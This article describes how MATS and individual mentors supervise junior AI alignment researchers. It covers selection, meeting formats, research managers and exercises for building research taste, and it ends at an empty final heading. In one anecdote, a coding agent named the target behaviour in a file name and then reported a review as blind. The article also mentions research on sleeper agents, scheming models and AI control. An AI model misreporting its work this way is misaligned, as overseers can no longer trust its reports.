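# How senior researchers should mentor junior alignment researchers: practices and disputes

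## How mentoring programs are organized

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and of how to detect when they do not. People learn to do it mostly by working under someone who already does. For most newcomers who find such a person, the route is a fellowship of about three months: a senior researcher, the mentor, supervises the project of a junior researcher, the fellow, usually on top of a full-time research job. The best documented of these programs is MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London and pairs fellows with mentors in AI alignment, security and governance. (MATS used to call its fellows "scholars".)

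### Why the training takes this form

A shortage of mentors shapes much of how these programs are designed. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly in technical AI safety, who described plenty of talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only so many people before the quality of the guidance drops, and extra funding does not change that. Organizations therefore look for recruits who need little supervision, and the evidence they trust most is a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate. A fellowship can lead to such a recommendation because a mentor whom other employers know has watched the fellow do research for several months.

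Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires apprenticeship, because some of what a mentor knows is hard to put into writing. A doctorate offers years of apprenticeship, but many alignment researchers work at companies and nonprofits and have no doctoral students. A fellowship lets them mentor juniors for a few months without hiring them, while the program pays the stipend and arranges housing and office space.

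*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95% of the mentors surveyed from that winter's program said mentoring one more fellow would have taken time away from their own projects.

Some of the people who hire from short programs complained in interviews with MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would allow them to screen four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. MATS later added a longer option, opening applications in August 2026 for a Residency of 6 to 24 months, arguing that some problems need years of sustained work.

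### Phases and size

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at the AI company Anthropic. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which organized the trial, asked discussion leaders from an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants. It interviewed those recommended and paid the ones it chose for six weeks at ten hours a week. The participants worked through Hubinger's reading list. Then each picked a piece of research from a set he had selected, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and wrote a clearer version that also expanded on it. Hubinger read the results and decided who would go on to a two-month program of new research on problems from his own list.

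*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors by the summer of 2023. For Summer 2026, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest program up to then. The number of fellows per mentor fell from four to just over one, although part of the fall may come from streams in which several mentors share the same fellows. MATS also moved to three programs a year in the autumn of 2026.

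Fellows who go through a program at the same time form a cohort. Each fellow belongs to a stream, which is made up of one or more mentors and their fellows, with a shared research agenda. The main program is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they work more independently with their mentor's continued support. About 80% of those who apply get it. According to MATS, the decision depends on an endorsement from the fellow's own mentor and a double-blind review of the fellow's written plan and presentation.

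MATS will run its Winter 2027 program from January 19 to April 10. It offers housing, meals, travel, a stipend of $6,400 a month, and a monthly computing budget of up to $16,000 in technical fields and $8,000 in others. Extension fellows receive $7,680 a month.

Most MATS streams select fellows through the same process, though several well-known mentors do it differently. For Winter 2027, applicants submitted a general application and then took standardized tests or answered stream-specific questions. Mentors reviewed the candidates, often using their own interviews and work tests. Mentors and applicants then ranked each other, and a matching process used both sets of rankings to determine offers. Fellows admitted this way know who their mentor will be before the program starts and typically have their own project.

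### One mentor and a selection funnel

Neel Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models through their internal workings. He chooses his fellows by watching them do research. For his 2025 intake, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem they chose and sent him a write-up of what they had learned. About 32 entered a paid five-week online phase. For the first three weeks, they prepared part-time through reading, talks and small joint projects. For the last two, they worked full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose about eight people for the 12-week main program, based largely on their work in the sprint. They again worked in pairs, and each pair wrote a paper.

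Nanda's Summer 2026 intake had the same structure, with five weeks online for about 32 candidates and then 12 weeks in person for about eight, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025). The share advancing past the online phase was slightly smaller than in the winter of 2023–24, when he admitted 30 people to the online phase and 10 to the main program.

This method lets the mentor see a sample of the actual job. Nanda holds no interviews, as he explained in a comment on *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the usual process. A work sample also gives a chance to people whose records would not have got them in. Five of the eight fellows in his mid-2025 cohort had done hardly any interpretability before. Hubinger's trial worked on a similar principle, although a distillation mainly tests whether a person understands other people's research,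 while a sprint tests whether they can produce some.

Three out of four candidates who reach the online phase work full-time for two weeks and part-time for three without getting a place in the stream. Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful, and that they will have to direct their own work because he is the only mentor for more than thirty participants. In the mid-2025 cohort, however, five people who did not advance found other MATS mentors through the online phase, and Nanda helped eight to ten others turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now has his own stream, also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda cannot take.

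Working in pairs makes it harder to judge each person, since two people hand in one piece of work. In the winter of 2023–24, the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects, so Nanda was in effect admitting pairs. One advantage for a mentor is that the pair has already shown it can work together.

### A pool of mentors

Applicants to the Anthropic Stream apply to a group of mentors at once and settle on one only after the program begins. For Summer 2026, MATS called this group the "megastream", and its mentors included Hubinger and Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the same procedure under the newer name, Anthropic Stream.

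The stream opens with a pitch session. In the summer version, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects they would like to supervise, and fellows can pitch ideas too. The fellows then have about a week to try projects out and look for early signs that one will fail. They state their preferences at the end of that week, and the stream assigns projects in the second. The researcher who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, makes the main decisions at its milestones and is the first person the fellow goes to for advice. Other supervisors who like the project can join as co-mentors. They attend meetings when the project needs them, and some become as involved as the primary mentor.

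Unlike in Nanda's funnel, the testing happens after admission, and fellows test the project. Nobody loses a place because an idea turns out badly in the first week. Fellows can compare supervisors and topics first-hand, which an application form does not allow, and a second mentor can help when the first is busy. Shared software and a shared application also save each mentor some work.

The arrangement has drawbacks. A week of trials takes up a tenth of a ten-week program. Applicants can name preferred mentors but may not get them, and they accept the offer without knowing who will supervise them or on what project. Several supervisors may give contradictory advice, which is presumably why a primary mentor has the final word in this stream. A pool of this kind also needs many mentors with related interests and shared tools, so it suits Anthropic and its partners but not a lone theorist with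 an unusual agenda.

### Several fellows on one project

Some streams at Google DeepMind put two or three fellows on the same project. In one of them, according to MATS, the company's mentors will probably present a joint list of projects, and each project will then get at least one main mentor. The mentor divides the 12 weeks into short research sprints with deadlines. Between weekly meetings, the fellows discuss experiments and write code together, and they settle most low-level details without the mentor. Another DeepMind stream instead expects each fellow to own a project and consult the mentor as needed.

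Meeting three fellows as a team for an hour each week takes one hour of a mentor's time instead of the three that separate meetings would take. Fellows who get stuck can also ask a teammate the same day. But they depend on each other's work, so the stream asks for communication and team skills at admission. When three people produce one paper, it is also harder for employers to tell which of them could have done it alone, so they have to rely more on the mentor's account of who did what.

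The DeepMind stream looks for strong machine learning engineers and groups them together. John Wentworth, an alignment theorist who mentored in the summer of 2022, deliberately mixed his teams, giving each a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator" (a blend of "distiller" and "facilitator"). He gives separate reasons for each part of this design in *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022).

Wentworth pairs theorists with experimenters because research needs both skills and few people are strong in both, though one person could in principle do both. The number of possible theories is enormous and almost all of them are wrong, so researchers need a great deal of information to narrow the field, and experiments are an efficient way to get it. But the world has too many variables to try every combination, so experimenters need theory to decide where to look. Wentworth's example is the transistor,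 whose inventors went back and forth between odd behavior in semiconductors, theories to explain it, and devices that did not quite work as the theories predicted.

The distillitator role comes from a claim, which Wentworth credits to fellow alignment theorist Nate Soares, that turning a vague intuition into rigorous mathematics is work for at most two people, and that the second should only facilitate. The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back until both have the same picture in mind. The facilitator may not offer suggestions, because these can easily replace a half-formed idea with a different one. Wentworth thinks the skill of keeping one's own picture in line with another person's also makes for good expository writing, so the distillitator writes up the team's results too.

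Wentworth's rule of thumb is that three people can work actively on the same thing in the same place. With a fourth, someone is usually watching unless the team splits up the work, and a team of five starts to break into subgroups. Each member has a role and must make sure that its work gets done when nobody else is doing it, but Wentworth encourages everyone to do some of everything so that they understand each other's work.

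Wentworth called all this his current best guess. He supports it by reasoning about how discovery happens, not by comparing kinds of team, and he gives no evidence for his general rule about group size. Recruitment is also a practical obstacle. He found experimentalists the easiest to identify, because a record in machine learning is a fair guide, and theorists the hardest, especially since promising theorists are often bad at explaining their theories. A mentor whose agenda is mostly empirical would have little use for a full-time theorist and may do better with the DeepMind arrangement. Wentworth's design has more to offer when the main difficulty is putting a half-formed idea into words.

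### The research manager

A mentor's time is limited, often to an hour or so a week, however the stream groups its fellows, so MATS employs research managers who meet most fellows weekly. They help fellows plan, get past obstacles and prepare for meetings with the mentor. They also help with matters the mentor may never hear about, such as poor sleep, a quarrel with a collaborator or a job application. They sometimes comment on research plans and drafts, but the mentor sets the scientific direction.

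The role grew out of an earlier service called Scholar Support, which offered coaching to any fellow who asked for it. MATS kept this coaching separate from evaluation. Rocket, Gil and colleagues, writing about the summer of 2023, explain that mentors judge fellows for the extension, and possibly for outside funders too, so fellows have a reason to hide problems from their mentor, the person best placed to solve them. For example, a fellow who has lost two weeks to a bug or does not understand the method may hide this to look competent. So the coaches did not share what they heard with anyone who evaluated fellows, including mentors. MATS called this "air-gapping" support from evaluation, a term borrowed from keeping a secure computer off every network.

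Coaching was voluntary, and fellows used it unevenly. In the summer of 2023, ten of the 60 fellows accounted for half of all coaching hours, and 11 never booked a session. The coaches also had little contact with mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, so nobody noticed when both had the same difficulty. In the autumn of 2023, a MATS coordinator and Perez piloted compulsory weekly check-ins. One staff member met with each of Perez's fellows, asked about the research itself, and summarized the answers in a weekly report for Perez. MATS judged the pilot a success and made research management its main form of support.

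The change also weakened the separation between support and evaluation, since the report goes to an evaluator. Rocket, Gil and colleagues had said in advance that summaries would reach mentors only with the fellow's consent, and the research manager on Perez's projects used to let fellows edit the reports before sending them. These safeguards help, but they do not restore the old separation. One mentor in the winter of 2023–24 liked getting updates from a second person because they could reveal things the fellow had not mentioned, which is also what a nervous fellow would fear. MATS does keep community managers, whose work includes emotional support and conflicts with mentors, and its policy was still to keep evaluation out of that kind of help.

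In a discussion of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, one commenter proposed that fellows should gradually take over writing the reports, because researchers need to know how to keep a supervisor informed. Someone replying for MATS granted the point but objected that fellows have only ten weeks to finish a project, and that learning to report would take time from research.

In the survey from that winter, all the mentors who answered agreed that they could have provided some of what research managers provide, but 57% said they probably would not have found the time. Among the fellows, 7% thought their mentor would have stepped in and done the manager's job better. The mentors' clearest complaint was about expertise, with 40% of those who had a research manager suggesting that the manager could use more research experience.

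## How much to direct a project, and how often to meet

Research managers leave the science to the mentor. Nanda lists what a mentor contributes there, starting with research ideas, because coming up with good ones is the hardest skill for a newcomer. The mentor also helps decide which experiments to run first and presses the fellow to change direction when a project is going nowhere. A mentor who knows the literature can point to earlier work and standard baselines, and can find flaws in a result that the fellow is too close to the work to notice. Mentors also notice skills that fellows don't know they lack, help them explain their findings, and later vouch for them to employers. Nanda adds that many people work better when they report to someone, though it also adds to their stress.

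When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. He explains that a mentor's judgment takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use. A fellow might spend a week on an experiment when the mentor could have seen in five minutes that it would not settle the question.

MATS (2026) told applicants in January that its mentors differ in how much direction they give, how often they meet fellows, and whether they focus on framing the problem or on technical details.

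### Who picks the project

Some mentors decide the topic themselves. In a stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks from real incidents, the mentors assign the direction and give fellows "significant tactical freedom", according to MATS. Redwood Research also assigns projects by default, but its mentors will listen to a pitch. In autumn 2026, two mentors set only the general direction, the study of AI systems that scheme against their developers, and warned applicants that the exact project might still be unclear just before the program started.

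Other mentors offer a list of projects. The DeepMind stream that puts fellows in teams tells them not to expect to work on their own ideas. Another DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects and will consider a fellow's own idea if it is well argued and close to the mentor's interests. This mentor limits the choice of topic but is otherwise hands-off. Once fellows have chosen a project, they own it and should treat the mentor's suggestions as advice, not orders.

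A few mentors leave the choice of project largely to the fellow. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows what MATS calls "wide latitude", including to pursue ideas the mentor has not thought of. Fellows can try several projects in the first week, but the mentor must agree that the final choice is useful and feasible. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, discusses his current research and the fellow's interests with them, aiming to settle on a topic by the second week.

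Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who run a stream called Team Shard, allow much more time. A fellow in their early 2026 cohort recalled spending about five of the 12 weeks on small experiments before committing to a project. The fellow thought most other teams took two weeks at most.

The argument for assigning a topic is that it gives the fellow a good problem from the first day. The DeepMind mentor with the list of five picks projects that seem important and tractable, so that fellows have a fair chance of success. Perez says in *How I select alignment research projects* that he often starts instead by trying something quickly on a model, sees whether the result is interesting, and works out later what problem it might help with. He thinks this works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks that theirs makes sense.

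Beginners may also misjudge how hard a project should be. In a discussion of *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a guide by a summer 2023 fellow, one commenter argued that new researchers overvalue ambitious projects. The commenter said that repeating someone else's experiment with better analysis, for example, can quickly make a person an expert on a narrow subject. Another commenter had seen graduate students at top universities make the opposite mistake, but agreed that many early MATS fellows had aimed too high.

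The argument for letting fellows choose their own projects is that they need the practice. The hiring managers and research leads whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 wanted people who could find promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance. MATS called this perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. A fellow who receives a fully scoped project gets little practice at it. Choosing can also make the work feel more like the fellow's own. One former fellow of Turner and Cloud credits Turner with encouraging fellows to take their own ideas seriously, and another says they learned to form opinions about alignment and test them by experiment. Turner and Cloud chose these testimonials for their recruitment page, so the testimonials are better evidence of the mentors' aims than of how often the mentors achieve them.

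The case for having the mentor choose the topic is stronger for a first project in a ten-week program, because five weeks of exploration would use up half the time. The fellow can still make many of the smaller decisions. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez advises juniors to accept a senior colleague's general direction and explore which methods might work within it. The extension is a safer time for fellows to try a problem of their own.

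### How often to meet

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. But a research manager who wrote about the job described 30 minutes as the default, and several mentors in the 2026 programs offered 30 to 60 minutes. Applicants should therefore ask the mentor how much time to expect rather than rely on the program's figure.

| Mentor or organization | Scheduled weekly meetings | Other contact |
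|---|---|---|
| MATS minimum | 1 hour per fellow | Messages on Slack, a workplace chat service |
| Nanda | 1.5 hours per pair | Some support on Slack |
| Turner | About 45 minutes per fellow | Weekly team lunch, occasional meetings with Cloud |
| Demski | 1 hour per fellow, plus a 2-hour group meeting | Outside collaborators may join the group meeting |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | 1 hour per fellow, often 2 to 3 | About a quarter of the fellow's time goes to working with or learning from other researchers |

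With eight fellows, Nanda's format takes six hours a week, because he meets them in pairs for an hour and a half each. Turner's also takes six hours, plus lunch. Demski's would take ten, with eight hours of individual meetings and two with the group. Six hours is 15% of a 40-hour work week, and ten is 25%. These figures leave out time spent on messages, drafts and unscheduled calls.

Nanda and Turner would thus spend the same amount of time in individual or pair meetings, but each of Nanda's fellows would get twice as much meeting time as each of Turner's. In exchange, Nanda's fellows have to share a project. Demski's format gives each fellow three hours of contact, which is manageable with two or three fellows but hard with eight.

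The two formats in the table that offer the most mentor time both come from theoretical streams. ARC looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and Demski warns that a strong mathematician with no philosophical background may struggle to tell which theorems are useful. Without experimental results to go by between meetings, a theorist may have to ask the mentor whether the work is making progress. That is probably a good reason for theorists to meet more often.

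How a mentor spreads out meeting time also matters. The biosecurity mentor who gives fellows wide latitude meets them for 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday. A mentor who works on AI security strongly prefers several short meetings to one long one, except at the start. With more frequent meetings, a mentor can correct a mistake made on Monday without waiting a week. Team Shard's early 2026 cohort met its mentors every Thursday, and a fellow who described the program found the feedback precise but sometimes painful, because it could reveal that a whole day's work had been doomed from the start. The fellow advised answering a mentor's messages quickly, since a busy mentor who has just written is probably free to give feedback.

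Turner and Cloud also spend time with their fellows outside research. The whole team eats together every week, and in the summer of 2025 they lifted weights together twice a week. A former fellow said Turner's calmness made it feel safe to suggest many ideas and drop most of them. Any shared activity gives fellows more chances to mention a vague worry than they would have if they saw their mentor only when presenting results.

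### Perez's rules for a project

Perez has published the default rules for projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote them mainly for junior collaborators and suggests them as a starting point for new mentors. Each project has a shared Slack channel, and after every full day of work the fellow posts a short update with three parts:

- **Last:** what the fellow worked on, and how it went.
- **Next:** what the fellow plans to do.
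- **Blockers:** anything that is slowing the work down, including doubts.

Perez does not promise to answer the updates, and a reply can take up to a week. But he can skim them and step in if someone is spending time on the wrong thing. He asks fellows to explain each experiment in full because he supervises many projects and forgets details. If an update leaves out one or two, he may be unable to interpret the result, and another 12 hours may pass before he sees the clarification.

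At the weekly meeting, fellows present their plots and tables as slides and bring questions and a list of possible next steps, ranked by priority. Perez wants the list because people who know less about the project find it easier to rank options than to think of them. The list also gives fellows practice in planning and lets the mentor correct the plan. Meetings tend to spend too long on whatever comes up early, so fellows either decide what to discuss and for how long, or put the most important points first.

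Full-time fellows should also meet their collaborators at least once a week without Perez. Every four weeks they book a one-to-one with him, even if they have nothing to discuss, because some problems do not come up in front of a group. They can book extra meetings whenever they like.

Perez relaxes the rules for experienced researchers, such as those with two or more machine learning papers as first or joint first author. With more independent researchers, he is happy to have only the weekly meeting and occasional messages.

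Daily updates suit his kind of research because he tries to keep experiments under about 16 hours, so a fellow can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and prepare the next. Nanda has pointed out that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds. A fellow in that field may make dozens of decisions between daily updates, and the mentor can review only the most important.

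Perez also gives rough weights to the qualities he sees in strong collaborators. He limits them to highly experimental work on language models and excludes interpretability:

- **Getting ideas to work quickly (70%):** 45 points are for the speed of running experiments, and 25 for making methods work and finding out why they fail.
- **Driving the direction (20%):** half is for day-to-day choices, and half for deciding which research questions matter.
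- **Communicating clearly (5%).**
- **Other qualities (5%):** these include helping teammates and being open about problems.

His standard for speed is that a fellow who discusses an idea with him one day can report the next day whether it worked. He values speed highly because many ideas sound reasonable, and the one that works may be the fifth or twentieth tried. He gives execution even more weight for beginners, since he has usually scoped the project and set its direction himself. He also thinks beginners learn some direction-setting through execution, because he expects people who run many experiments to get better at choosing them. He thinks most people can do well on these criteria after 6 to 18 months of practice.

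Perez makes an exception for work where the uncertainty is conceptual. Hubinger, who now pitches projects to fellows in the Anthropic Stream, once took a week to think about which "model organisms" a project should demonstrate. These are AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a dangerous flaw so they can study it. Perez says that week helped the team settle on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behavior that safety training sometimes failed to remove. The team could not have learned what was worth demonstrating by running more experiments.

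### Now that agents write the code

Perez published his weights in 2024, and AI agents have since taken over much of the work he gave weight to. In MATS's interviews from late 2025, some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that agents were starting to build whole features. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd said that employers have mostly wanted people who can run experiments quickly, but that this is starting to change as coding agents make the engineering easier.

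Papailiopoulos (2026), a machine learning researcher, used to test a new idea by putting something together himself or asking a student to run a short experiment. He now gets the first answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without using anyone else's time. A mentor could check a project the same way before offering it to a fellow, which would make an assigned topic less risky.

Agents can also do some of the directing. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, several Claude agents each received a slightly different, deliberately vague starting point. They then proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments, analyzed the results and shared their findings. That covers most of what Perez gave 70% and some of what he gave 20%. However, the agents could get a numerical score for every idea, and many fellows work on questions with no such score.

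Speed still matters to mentors. Redwood advertised for "fast empirical iterators" for autumn 2026, and the fellow on Team Shard thought they were fast when they arrived, until Turner and Cloud showed them how much faster they could be. David Demitri Africa reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, sees a key shortage of smart people to carry out research.

But a fellow can now produce results quickly without understanding them. MATS also heard in its interviews that junior engineers often accept badly designed code from an agent, while experienced ones notice and fix it. The Team Shard fellow repeatedly asked Claude to arrange blind reviews of two datasets, in which other agents had to work out what behavior the data showed. Claude often named the behavior in the file name and then reported that the review had been blind. Newer models may not make that mistake, but a mentor still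 has to find out whether anyone has checked the work. The fellow recommends ending the weekly slides with examples of the prompts and training data, so the mentor can look at the evidence directly.

Perez's 45 points for speed therefore look too high as a measure of a fellow's own skill. A mentor in 2026 has more reason to ask why the fellow chose an experiment and how they know the result is real.

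### What goes wrong

A contractor for MATS interviewed seven people who had mentored in the summer and autumn of 2022, and asked what their fellows lacked. The mentors often brought up motivation, mental health and social skills, even when the questions were open-ended. Many fellows became discouraged if they did not find a promising direction quickly, or if the first one or two they tried failed. The most promising fellows stayed curious and energetic without a clear direction. The sample is small, and MATS had not yet introduced research managers, but later accounts describe several of the same problems.

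Fellows who choose their own topics are particularly at risk of losing heart, because a failed project can feel like evidence of poor judgment. One sign is that a fellow stops proposing new experiments after a bad result. Perez tells his collaborators that an experiment is a success if they learn from it, and that they can nearly always find another interesting direction. It probably helps if mentors say this before the first failure and agree with the fellow on a date for deciding whether to continue.

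Fellows with a hands-off mentor may also get stuck and hide it. Mentors said in the interviews that many fellows wasted time trying to solve everything alone, while the best asked other fellows and researchers for help. Distance makes the problem easier to hide. In *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a 2023 fellow describes having a mentor on another continent, who could not look into the office and see that the project had stalled. The fellow regretted treating the mentor as a boss to report to rather than a collaborator. Daily updates can expose the problem if the mentor checks them for repetition. A fellow who lists the same next step three days in a row, or describes progress but shows no plots, probably needs a call.

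Too few meetings can be a problem even when the mentor is willing to talk. Perez says that most people book too little of his time, especially one-to-one, and hardly ever too much. One of his fellows agreed, adding that collaborators underestimate how much it helps to tell him more than seems necessary. If a fellow hasn't booked an extra meeting by the third or fourth week, the mentor can schedule one. Arthur Conmy uses his regular weekly hour for a group meeting, but often arranges separate conversations to see how fellows are doing.

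A fellow with a very directive mentor risks becoming the mentor's engineer. The project may still go well and produce a paper, so neither of them has much reason to notice. One test is Perez's standard that by the time fellows are doing well, they propose better next steps than he would have, and he mostly approves them. If the mentor is still writing the plan in week eight, the fellow has had little practice making decisions, and the mentor will find it hard to tell an employer whether the fellow can work alone.

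Some fellows want to work as engineers for a while, and some mentors need engineers. The 2023 fellow saw mentors looking for three kinds of people: engineers to run experiments, assistants to help develop the mentor's ideas, and independent researchers who would find their own. Problems arose when fellows and mentors had different expectations. Some fellows struggled at the start because they were waiting for direction that the mentor did not intend to give, while others were given a fully planned project and would have liked more freedom.

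The same guide lists many other differences between mentors. Some read drafts closely and answer messages in detail, some rarely praise, some expect fellows to stay late, and some criticize only when asked. Mentors also vary in their management experience, their contacts and how well they keep professional boundaries. Boundaries matter in Berkeley because some mentors and fellows share a social circle. The author had the impression that less senior mentors more often wanted collaborators, while senior mentors with a developed agenda wanted either people to run experiments or people who needed little guidance.

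A mentor can prevent much of this confusion by describing the arrangement in advance. One mentor did this in a reply to the guide. He wrote that he was among the most junior mentors in the program and had time for things like reviewing code. He wanted people to join his projects or start new ones close to his interests, and he planned to work from the fellows' office about once a week. He added that anyone who wanted to develop ideas entirely from scratch should probably choose another mentor.

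## Teaching research taste

Fellows can rely on their mentor's judgment at weekly meetings, but after the program they need their own, which many researchers call research taste. Nanda uses the term for whatever guides research decisions that have no obvious answer, such as which problem to choose, whether a strange result deserves a closer look, whether an experiment will settle anything, and when to drop a project. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher whose exercises inspired some of Nanda's, uses the term more narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems.

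Nanda thinks people mostly learn research taste, though talent helps, and he divides it into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks wrong. A conceptual framework is knowledge that a researcher can reason with step by step and use to explain or overrule a gut feeling. In interpretability, this includes knowing how a language model passes information between its layers and what each standard technique can reveal. The strategic picture covers which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as a new contribution. Conviction keeps a researcher going when early experiments fail.

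Beginners usually become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are good. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to a flawed idea to listen to criticism, and he finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps them a lot. Mentees can't learn this way if their mentor vetoes every weak idea, though in a ten-week program any failure should be quick.

### Why beginners should borrow taste first

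People learn a skill faster when they find out sooner whether they got it right. Nanda sorts research skills by how long that takes and advises beginners to start with those that have the quickest feedback.

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
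| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to change direction; spotting a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

The boundaries are rough. Debugging is a fast skill, for instance, but people take much longer to learn to notice subtle bugs.

A fellow may correct hundreds of small coding mistakes during a program but will choose only one or two projects, and may leave before learning whether the choice was good. Nanda therefore tells beginners to "cheat" on the slowest skill to learn by taking an idea from a mentor or extending a published paper. He compares a researcher's intuition to a poorly initialized neural network that needs a lot of data. Doing projects alone provides that data slowly, like training by trial and error, but a mentor can provide it much faster because they can judge ten ideas in an hour.

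### Three exercises

In Nanda's first exercise, the fellow prepares for a meeting by writing down some questions, the answers the mentor will probably give, and the reasons. Suppose the fellow expects the mentor to choose the easier of two experiments, but the mentor chooses the other because the easier one would give the same result whichever explanation was true. That reason is more useful than the answer because the fellow can use it again. Fellows can also practice on papers by stopping after the introduction and guessing the methods and results, though Nanda warns that published papers are a biased sample and often contain flaws.

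In the next exercise, the fellow paraphrases the mentor's argument and asks what is missing, until the mentor agrees with the summary. This exposes misunderstandings that would go unnoticed if the fellow only nodded. Nanda calls it one of his most effective ways of learning from people.

In Olah's version of the third exercise, the fellow lists research ideas, a respected mentor scores each from 1 to 10, and they discuss their disagreements after the fellow has had time to think. Olah reasons that a proper test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. A mentor's opinion is less reliable than a test but much quicker to get. Nanda asks fellows to write down their own scores before they see the mentor's, so that they can't quietly adjust them.

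Here is a fictional example, in which a fellow wants to study how to detect lies told by a language model.

| Idea (invented) | Fellow's score | Mentor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Train a detector on the model's internal activity while it lies on request | 8 | 4 |
| Try an existing lie detector on a newer model | 4 | 8 |
| Have a second model read the conversation and flag lies | 5 | 6 |

They skip the third idea because their scores differ by only one point. On the first idea, the mentor explains that a model told to lie is following an instruction, so the detector might learn to recognize obedience instead of dishonesty. The fellow suggests adding lies that the model tells without being asked, and the mentor raises the score to 6. The fellow gave the second idea a 4 because it seemed unoriginal. The mentor replies that it would take three days and that other researchers would want to know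 if the detector failed. The fellow leaves with two questions for the next list: what else could produce this result, and would a negative result be useful?

If the fellow's and mentor's scores are closer next time, the fellow may have learned to use those questions, or may just have learned what the mentor likes. The mentor can find out which by asking the fellow for a reason with each score.

A mentor's scores are not a reliable standard for judging research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. When a researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, another researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their agreement with people outside the pair was then 68% for judgments made with strong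 confidence, but 49% across all judgments, so discussion alone did not improve agreement.

Baig and colleagues also looked at why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

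Before changing a score, the fellow should find out why the mentor's differs. If the mentor misread the idea, the fellow needs to explain it better. If they expect different results, a small experiment may settle the disagreement. It also helps if mentors say how confident they are. The raters had between six months and four years of experience and sometimes judged work outside their specialty, so a senior mentor judging familiar topics may be more consistent than they were.

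### Wentworth's workshops

Wentworth tried to train research skills directly. In the summer of 2022, his three-person teams spent three weeks on workshops, which he describes in *MATS Models*. Most of the exercises teach people to keep track of something extra while they work.

In the simplest exercise, a fellow reads the summary of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to invent a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner is supposed to complain whenever the example is too vague, but Wentworth found that almost nobody complains enough.

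In the workshop on fast experiment design, fellows looked for a quick way to examine a system that could reveal things they had not thought to ask about. Wentworth thinks an experiment should yield more than a yes-or-no answer. In machine learning, for example, he likes to compute the largest singular values of a matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in the directions it stretches them most. These values can confirm that information is passing through a narrow bottleneck, but they may also show a pattern nobody expected. The workshop relied heavily on Wentworth's feedback, so another mentor might find it hard to copy.

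In a conjecture workshop, two people turn an intuition into a mathematical claim. Wentworth's example starts with a party for ten people, which will fail unless all the invitations give the same time and place. More generally, to bring about one unlikely outcome, a person's actions have to be consistent with one another. The pair then tries to define these terms mathematically, and returns to the party to check that whatever can vary in the story can also vary in the formula.

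The alignment game tree is an exercise in choosing research problems. Participants list strategies for making AI safe, then how each could fail, how to repair it, and how the repair could fail. They look for difficulties that appear on many branches, since those are probably the important ones. When about 15 people built a tree together in one document, many complained that it was unmanageable.

Wentworth also recommends practicing on famous hard problems. He has spent at least a month on each of several, including the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking question about sequences of whole numbers), factoring large numbers quickly and beating the financial markets. In his view, people should try to solve the problem completely, even though they will probably fail. He thinks this teaches them to guess an answer before starting a long calculation, to check early for signs that they are on the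 wrong track, and to stop relying on standard methods. A month is a third of a typical fellowship, so a mentor could hardly fit even one such problem into the main program.

Participants said they got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he did not know how often people should repeat them or whether the skills would last. He estimated that he would need about a year instead of three weeks, mostly for technical study and hard problems, to produce researchers with skills like his own.

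### How the six-week course went

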